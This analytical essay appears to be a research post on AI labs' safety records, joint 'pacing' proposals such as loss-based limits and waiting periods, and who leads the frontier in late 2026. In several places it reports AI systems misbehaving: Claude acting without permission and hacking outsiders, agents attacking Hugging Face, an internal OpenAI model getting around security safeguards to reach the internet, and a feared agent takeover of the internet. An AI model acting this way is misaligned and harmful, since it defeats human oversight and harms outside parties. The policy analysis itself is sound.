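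Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is more effective than its own, if it can do so at a comparable cost. It also aims to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. That is an improvement, because these promises can only raise standards. But if every company promised only to match its rivals' improvements, they could all keep their promises by doing nothing, so one company would still have to raise its standards first.

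### Calvin's list

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on October 19 that Anthropic still wasn't addressing the main criticism of its leaked draft bill. He also listed nine things that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei answered two days later. The table is based on Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
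|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending of computing power on faster AI research | Ordinary business from before the labs' joint call for pacing |
| The new RSP, and a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company | The company needs flexibility |
| A letter to Congress blaming a badly configured test after Claude hacked outsiders, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

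Amodei also argued that Anthropic's costly safety decisions over the previous year far outweighed Calvin's list. Besides those already described, he cited its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive and doesn't see any of them as a scheme. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

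Amodei counts what Anthropic gave up, while Calvin asks how its conduct affects the race. A large sacrifice can do little to reduce existential risk, and a routine purchase of chips can greatly increase it. The gift of stock, for instance, may have been a larger sacrifice than the 14-day wait, but it doesn't make the next Claude any easier to control.

Amodei's answer is least convincing on computing power. Anthropic's case for being in front is that it differs from an ordinary competitor, but like every leading lab, it buys chips and uses AI to speed up its research. These decisions do the most to set the speed of the field. If a leader who dismissed existential risk would make the same investments, the current leader's concern doesn't make that part of the race safer.

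### Whether the lead is large enough to use

CA23 treats Anthropic's investments as a better guide to its strategy than its essays. On this reading, the company plans to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. After that, it would let AI rapidly improve itself and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that makes the world permanently safe from dangerous AI.

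CA23 grants that this is one of the few fully worked-out plans for reaching lasting safety, and that it might even be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. But the pause in the middle is a problem, because CA23 expects a lead of under a month, which would leave very little time to solve problems that have resisted years of work.

If Anthropic were one month ahead and OpenAI kept going at full speed, the six-week training delay would leave Anthropic about two weeks behind. CA23 published this criticism on November 29, one day before Amodei announced the delay, and the delay doesn't fit well with racing as fast as possible. Anthropic may have accepted it because OpenAI had slowed down too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that OpenAI's own safety problems had delayed it by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic was able to be careful partly because of its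 rival's problems, and not only because of its own attitude.

Nate Soares (So8res) makes a different complaint, that Anthropic doesn't behave sensibly even by its own leaders' beliefs. He also criticises how the company communicates. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected Amodei's account of his concerns almost immediately.

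One evasive interview answer is weak evidence of what Amodei believes, and eleven days after Soares's post he published an essay calling for laws that could block the training of dangerous models. But a leading lab that is concerned about the risk is supposed to help the public and lawmakers understand it, and the lab can't do that if its chief executive avoids the plainest question about it.

### What a dismissive leader would have done

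The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, grades AI companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. CA23 thinks Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved in everyday ways than OpenAI's. But the companies closest to Anthropic in the index are OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders also worry about existential risk. These comparisons are therefore better evidence of how concerned labs differ from each other than of how a dismissive lab would act in the lead.

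A leading lab that dismissed existential risk would probably have taken some of the same precautions. No company wants customers to use its product to break into banks, so almost any leader would have restricted Mythos for a while. But fear of lawsuits doesn't seem enough to explain a four-month restriction. OpenAI took less than four weeks over Astra, though the two models and their safeguards may not have been comparable. A dismissive lab would probably have adopted biological filters too, since it could still fear terrorists, but it would be more likely than Anthropic to loosen them once rivals began using them as a selling point against it.

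The September reassignments are weaker evidence that taking existential risk seriously made a difference. Claude had acted without permission, and a company that dismissed the risk might also have moved engineers to security after such embarrassing incidents.

A leading lab that dismissed existential risk would probably have been less likely to support SB 53. Even OpenAI, whose leaders say they fear this risk, has lobbied against mandatory outside audits. A lab that thought the danger was imaginary would have had no reason to ask for a stronger law than it got, except perhaps to burden smaller competitors. It also wouldn't have invited evaluators to work inside the company before anyone required it to.

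The November measures are the strongest evidence that a lab's attitude to existential risk matters. Anthropic delayed its next model when a rival's best model was about as good as its own, although no incident, law or customer forced it to. The 14-day wait makes little sense for a company that doesn't expect AI to become dangerous by improving itself. Both measures are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars Anthropic has committed to making its models more capable, and a leading lab that dismissed existential risk would have spent that money too.

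## The proposals to slow down together, July to December 2026

A concerned lab that slows down alone may lose first place to a less careful rival. If several leading labs are concerned, they could slow down together and keep their places. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe far more than restraint by one lab does. Starting in July 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed several common rules.

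### From a petition to an accord

The first proposal came from employees, who in July published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed it, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need for a slower pace.

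The petition is good evidence that people in rival companies share a worry, even at Meta, whose chief executive once dismissed it. It is weaker evidence that the companies would accept a limit, because signing did not commit anyone's employer to anything, and Altman could support the petition without promising to slow OpenAI down.

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

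His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

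Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and need government support. The likely obstacle is competition law, which generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Two labs that both want to slow down may therefore need a government's help to agree to do it.

At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, and the administration was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary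 Super Intelligence Accord* also reports that the Accord itself created no binding rules.

Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended. A company can want that without fearing extinction, so it should be possible to bring a lab that dismisses existential risk into an agreement on audits. But the Accord may have attracted so many companies because it doesn't limit how fast they can develop AI.

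### A shared measure of progress

To limit progress together, the labs need a common way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on November 22. He suggested comparing models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If $P(x_i)$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over $N$ tokens is

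$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(x_i).$$

A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is $e^L$, so a loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published this figure, also called log-perplexity, for 13 of its models, tested on the same sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and later models below 0.8, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese account of both labs' proposals. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

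Under the proposed "common limits", developers would commit not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested.

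By InfoQ's account, OpenAI's models began solving a series of open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. At the recent rate, a lab at that level would reach 0.70 in

$$\frac{0.76 - 0.70}{0.156} \approx 0.38 \text{ years},$$

or under five months, and 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, it would have taken roughly three years. A common limit in that range would therefore need agreement soon.

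Measuring loss can reveal a sudden improvement however the lab achieved it, including through better algorithms discovered by AI. A limit on the computing power used in training would miss improvements from better algorithms. For this reason, a METR employee thought loss was a much better measure for pacing than computing power alone, but wasn't sure it was the right one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

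But the labs can't compare their figures directly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 76 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58. The second model would appear far past a limit of 0.70 even though it is no more capable than the first. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the labs would also need a common test text that neither had trained on.

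A harder problem is that a limit on pretraining loss doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A lab could stop pretraining at the agreed loss and still use reinforcement learning to make its model much more dangerous.

Publishing the data put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because it gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, thanked Pachocki and said it was more than Anthropic had shared. On December 4, twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that he is keen to work on shared measures, although he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. This is a small race to the top, with OpenAI setting the example and Anthropic following it. It suggests that a lab can influence its rival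 without being the only leader or the most worried one.

### Two proposals on the same day

Amodei published his second essay on November 30. He had been asking for regulation for months. In June he wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November essay adds rules about speed. Amodei proposes five principles for a federal law:

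1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models, and the government can block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company has to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.
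5. Companies can't train or deploy models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match.

Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future by building it. They proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and referred to Pachocki's measure as a way to track progress.

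| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Dangerous capabilities, alignment and security | Pretraining loss and other measurements, and AI's intelligence relative to people's |
| Who checks | Embedded evaluators and a government agency or its licensed testers | Developers, under shared norms and transparency standards |
| What triggers a slowdown | A significantly more capable model, or a capability threshold without matching safeguards | A common limit reached before the monitoring milestone |
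| How long it lasts | 60 to 90 days at first for each such model, longer if the agency decides; at a threshold, until the safeguards are ready | Until developers reach the milestone |
| What makes it binding | Federal law, which states could go beyond in most areas | Commitments by developers under an industry standard |

As Reece (2026) points out in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it should become.

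These aims are compatible. The waiting period restricts what a lab can do with a finished model, while a limit on loss restricts which model it can train next. A regulator could use loss for one of the thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle, and embedded evaluators could check that labs report it honestly. Kaplan also says labs could adopt OpenAI's limits individually, which might avoid some of the legal trouble with a formal agreement.

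The labs would find it harder to agree on who decides when a slowdown ends. A 60-day wait ends on a known date, whether or not anyone has learned to control the model. A wait for a milestone could last for years, and a lab losing money every month would be tempted to declare the milestone reached too early. Someone independent should decide, but OpenAI has fought mandatory outside audits in several states.

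The companies have also slowed down for different reasons in practice. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic's six-week delay did not follow such an incident.

Some critics think both labs mainly want to hold back their competitors. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, made the most specific charge, which InfoQ reports in full. Amodei says the rules he proposes should fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. But the sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with $10^{25}$ computing operations. Sacks puts today's frontier at about $10^{27}$, a hundred times higher, and notes that California and New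 York set their thresholds at $10^{26}$. He argues that because Anthropic's definition also counts later training, a start-up that adapts a free model could face audits and embedded evaluators.

Sacks is right that a threshold this low would burden companies that aren't close to leading. Raising it to $10^{26}$ would still cover the leading labs, so his objection doesn't count against pacing in general. By accepting the change, Anthropic could show that it isn't trying to hold back small competitors.

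Amodei's essay already takes a softer position on another disputed part of that draft, its override of state law. He now writes that a federal law should primarily set a minimum standard and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points.

### Why worried labs may still not cooperate

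Shaya Zarkesh thinks concern about AI can make this kind of cooperation harder. His open letter to his former colleagues is dated November 26, and he updated it on December 1. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team. He still believes Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he became disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might cause Anthropic to fall behind.

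The belief behind this, as Faisal (2026) summarises it in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, is that Anthropic must lead because only it will take the right precautions. A company that believes this would see racing as a duty. If it were racing for profit, it might agree to slow down if its competitors did too, since they would all save money. But if it thinks its rivals would endanger everyone, it has a moral reason to refuse any agreement that could let them catch up.

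The same belief makes a rival's safety proposals look like tactics. If OpenAI proposes a limit on loss per token, someone at Anthropic can suspect it of choosing a measure that would stop Anthropic first. If Anthropic proposes a federal law while its models lead, someone at OpenAI can suspect it of trying to preserve the current ranking. Both suspicions are reasonable, and neither is easy to disprove from outside. They also raise enmity, in the sense used in the 2013 race model.

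Zarkesh writes that after leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and that his perspective changed more than he expected. He is only one former employee, and someone who left with doubts was likely to hear them confirmed. But he worked inside the company, and his account is consistent with its description of its own lead as necessary for safety.

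The best reply is that the labs should let outsiders inspect them, because trust without verification is unsafe. A lab that slows down because it trusts a rival can lose badly if the rival continues in secret, and both companies have gone back on safety promises before. Amodei had already called embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared them with the supervisors who work inside some banks.

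I find this reply convincing about cheating, but Zarkesh's complaint goes further than that.

Although an evaluator can confirm that a lab has kept to a limit, no evaluator can persuade a lab to accept a limit that would make it lose first place if the lab believes the world depends on its staying ahead.

### Whether the proposals buy enough time

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks they would achieve too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much each waiting period would delay two milestones. These medians come from the group's own model and have wide uncertainty.

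| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

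In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. Lifland estimates that the proposed waiting period would provide less than half a year. The regulator would have to extend it substantially, or the fifth principle would have to provide the rest of the time.

Lifland doesn't think a year or two would be enough anyway. He expects making the risk very small to take many years of slower development, longer than the US lead over China, so a purely domestic slowdown would be too short. His group proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the US lead. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

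They disagree mostly because they have different views on how hard alignment is. If careful engineering and another year or two of research can solve it, a domestic law could provide much of the time needed. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without arguing for it. But Lifland's longer estimate is also a judgement, since nobody has yet aligned a system much smarter than people.

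The AI Futures Project also objects to both labs' method, which would let development continue past a threshold if a company could show that its safeguards were good enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares a similar approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is might find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. He adds that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements, under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could end up continuing as before with official approval.

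His group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. The cap would slow a lab before it reached the threshold, and a regulator could apply it without first deciding whether a particular model was safe. It would also restrain labs whose leaders see no danger, though those leaders would have little reason to accept it voluntarily.

### What the labs had agreed by early December

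| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Agreed by six companies in the White House Accord, but voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic; OpenAI hosted its first assessments in November |
| Publication of pretraining loss | Done by both labs, without an agreed common test |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research | Adopted by Anthropic alone, as an experiment |
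| 60-to-90-day wait and government power to block training | Proposed by Amodei for federal law |
| Common limit based on loss | Proposed by OpenAI, without an agreed limit or milestone |
| International framework for slowing down | Requested in the July petition and in Amodei's third step |

The US government had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed some of their work that autumn, but they had not agreed on a common limit to their pace, so either could speed up again without breaking a promise to the other.

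## Changes of leader in autumn 2026, and the labs next in line

Three companies held or shared first place among released models in autumn 2026. Each change of leader resulted from an ordinary product release rather than a law or financial shock.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks them on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Epoch AI, a research group, ranks models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the longest lead of any model on the ECI. No lead in autumn 2026 lasted nearly as long.

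OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives first ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Google had led earlier in the year, when its Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored four points above Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google then released nothing above its smaller Flash class for more than seven months. On September 30 it released Gemini 4 Argon, which matched GPT-6 Astra and scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

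Four weeks later, on October 28, Google took the lead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had been first the day before, with 58 points to Astra's 57, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a score of 59 for Google's new model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The model led in four of the nine evaluations, but not in coding.

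Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it set an ECI record of 174, five points above Astra. OpenAI roughly tied that score on November 17 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Date | First on the Intelligence Index | First on the ECI |
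|---|---|---|
| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 59 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly level |

Google's first place lasted less than three weeks, and only on one of the two indexes.

### What the scores leave out

A gap between two released models mostly shows which company released last. The best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead would normally take about four months to close. OpenAI closed Fable 5.2's lead in eight days, so it presumably had GPT-6.2 nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out.

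Public rankings can also put the wrong company first because they omit unreleased models. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, the same month Anthropic began holding back its Mythos models. If internal models are counted, Anthropic was probably ahead for much of the time that a public ranking had Google first. Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for November.

Even a model on sale may have a less restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. The public ranking therefore covers Fable, the version with more of its dangerous abilities blocked.

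The scores also depend on how the testers build the index. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that comparisons published in early September put Anthropic ahead 66 to 61 because they used an outdated version of the Intelligence Index. On the current version, both models scored 53. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 when it led and 30 on the version in use that September, but the drop isn't evidence that the model got worse. Raschka, who tracks the index, records the date of each score for this reason.

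Small gaps in the ranking may be due to chance. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so there is a 28% chance that the ranking has them in the wrong order.

Which model leads also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and AI self-improvement, but finds it bad at software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests models on Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, with which it had tied on the ECI, but neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

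The most important ability for existential risk is probably how much a model can speed up the building of its successors, which neither index measures directly. Still, the rankings show that at least three companies are close to the front, so a forecast of who will lead in a year should give each of them a real chance.

### Whether safety practice changed with first place

If leading makes a lab more or less careful, its practices should change when it gains or loses first place. Google provides the clearest example. It gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, mainly people working on cyber defence. Three weeks later it launched Gemini 4 Neon, which was open to the public from the first day, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) scored Neon one point higher than Carbon.

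Google was cautious with Carbon, which led, but open with the slightly stronger Neon, which came third. This doesn't establish that being overtaken made Google less careful, because it had also restricted Argon, which never led on its own, and it may have used the three weeks to finish its safeguards. Neon may also be worse at hacking than Carbon, despite its higher overall score.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, the day it released the model. In the card, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI had already treated GPT-6 Astra as critical in September.

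OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners until July 9 at the US government's request, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. The company's larger changes that year followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and the warning about Astra's hacking abilities, neither of which was related to its rank among AI labs.

Anthropic's training delay is the only measure consistent with a link between leading and acting on safety. The company announced it three weeks after Fable 5.2 took the ECI record. By then OpenAI had tied the record, so Anthropic did not have a comfortable lead to give up. None of this is a strong test of the link, because companies rewrite safety policies over months, while first place was changing within weeks.

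### The five candidates

Any of five American companies could plausibly lead if the order changed again: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Chinese labs are further behind. For the Future of Life Institute's summer index, seven outside experts graded all five American companies on the same evidence, which covered 37 indicators in six areas. The scores below use the American grading scale, on which an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

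| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Grade six months earlier | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
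| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

**Anthropic** has the leaders most worried about existential risk and the best marks. The experts praised it for publishing the principles its models should follow and the instructions it gives them, and asked it to restore its promise to pause. It has to keep growing to pay for its enormous computing commitments.

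**OpenAI**'s leaders also warn of catastrophe, and the company scores as well as Anthropic on existential safety. Its weakness is that its politics don't match its warnings. Greg Brockman, who signed the November statement about keeping people in control, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the group's aim as discouraging AI regulation. OpenAI was also so short of computing power in the autumn that it turned away subscribers.

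**Google DeepMind** is led by Demis Hassabis, who has worried about AI safety for longer than almost anyone else in the industry and, like Amodei, supports a conditional pause. Its safety framework now covers misaligned models and internal use. But Hassabis runs only one division of Google, and the Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which body in the company could stop a release against the executives' wishes. Google's record on publishing safety information is also uneven. In 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety information.

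Google may have the most secure supply of computing power, because it designs its own chips. Broadcom, which produces them, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Google also earns money from other businesses, so it could withstand a long delay more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Of these labs, **Meta** comes closest to dismissing existential risk. Zuckerberg's 2016 remark is one sign of this. Another is that Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejected fears of extinction for years. But Meta's published safety policy has improved and now covers loss of control, and the company pays outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. The experts were less impressed by how it treats critics, citing its enforcement of an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging it. Meta builds its own data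 centres and can pay for them with advertising revenue.

**xAI** has the lowest grade of the five in every area except existential safety, where it and Meta both fail. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI's framework sets danger thresholds but has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one. In 2025 the company launched Grok 4 without the safety report that its main rivals normally publish, and it was the only one of the five not to answer the institute's survey. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data centre.

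A leader's concern about AI risk is not enough to earn a lab a good grade. Musk has warned about AI since before he helped found OpenAI, yet his lab, xAI, scores half as much as Meta. Among the other four companies, those with more worried leaders do get better grades.

### Whether concern and capability go together

Some people think a lab that dismisses existential risk is unlikely to lead at all. They argue that someone who expects AI to transform the world will invest early, when it looks like a bad investment to everyone else, and can also easily imagine the transformation going wrong. Researchers who expect this transformation want colleagues who do too, so talent collects at the labs that are most worried. Someone who thinks AI is just another useful product has no reason to fear it or to risk a company on it.

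The top three labs fit this pattern well. People who were worried about AI founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic before the technology made much money. LeCun fits too, because he doubted both that AI would endanger humanity and that language models could reach human-level intelligence. Meta, where he worked, fell behind despite having money, chips and excellent researchers.

xAI's record is usually offered as further support. All eleven of Musk's co-founders have left, and estimates in the spring put the company three to seven months behind the leaders. But this is evidence for something else. Musk believes in powerful AI as firmly as anyone, so his company's troubles can't show that dismissive labs fail. At most they suggest that a lab that neglects safety also struggles to keep good people, and the founders may have left over other matters.

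The three successes are also closer to one independent observation than to three, because the founders knew each other and had heard the same arguments. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's founders started it in response to DeepMind.

I think the pattern was real when AI seemed unlikely to pay off, and that it is getting weaker. Belief gave a lab an advantage when few investors would pay for large training runs. Now that AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year, a company can want to lead for purely commercial reasons. It can also buy talent. Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025 under a new chief, Alexandr Wang, and offered researchers huge pay packages. By October 2026 its Muse Wonder model scored 1659 on a test of office work, against 1638 for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 1609 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the overall index. These scores show that Meta and xAI are still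 competitive, though one test doesn't make either the leader.

A lab that falls behind can regain the lead, as Google did. It went more than seven months without releasing a new flagship model, but was in first place four weeks after it released one. xAI could also catch up, because a new owner or a better team would start with more computing power than most rivals have.

Automation could weaken the pattern further. A lab needs people who believe in its mission because people do the research. As models take over more of that work, xAI can use chips to replace some of the talent it has lost, and any lab loses less research capacity when people resign over safety.

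### How much worse a replacement would be

Measured by overall score, OpenAI is 0.38 points below Anthropic, Google DeepMind 0.65, Meta 1.34 and xAI 2.01. To estimate what losing Anthropic would cost, we also need the chance that each of the others takes over. Suppose, purely for illustration, that those chances are 60% for OpenAI, 30% for Google DeepMind, and 5% each for Meta and xAI. The expected fall in the leader's score is then

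$$0.6(0.38) + 0.3(0.65) + 0.05(1.34) + 0.05(2.01) \approx 0.59,$$

a little over half a letter grade. Meta and xAI account for more than a quarter of that fall, although they have only a 10% chance between them. Someone who wants a safe replacement should therefore worry less about whether OpenAI or Google comes next and more about anything that could knock out all three of the top labs together.

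These points aren't units of risk, and the overall score includes matters such as privacy and watermarks. On existential safety alone, Anthropic and OpenAI get a D+, Google gets a D, and Meta and xAI get an F. A D+ is worth 1.3 points, so replacing Anthropic with xAI would lower the leading lab's grade by 1.3 points, less than half the 2.7 points Anthropic would have to gain to earn an A.

Some people who expect every current alignment method to fail on superhuman AI argue that it would be better for Anthropic and OpenAI to fall far behind, because Google would then face less competition and could slow down. The 2013 race model supports part of this argument, since a larger lead lets a concerned leader be more careful. But Google would have to use its lead to be more careful, and its four model releases in seven weeks don't suggest that it was looking for a chance to slow down.

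The grades are also old. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the Hugging Face attack, before Google disclosed that its models had hacked three companies, and before either leading lab delayed any training. In the previous six months Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, so the order could easily have changed again.

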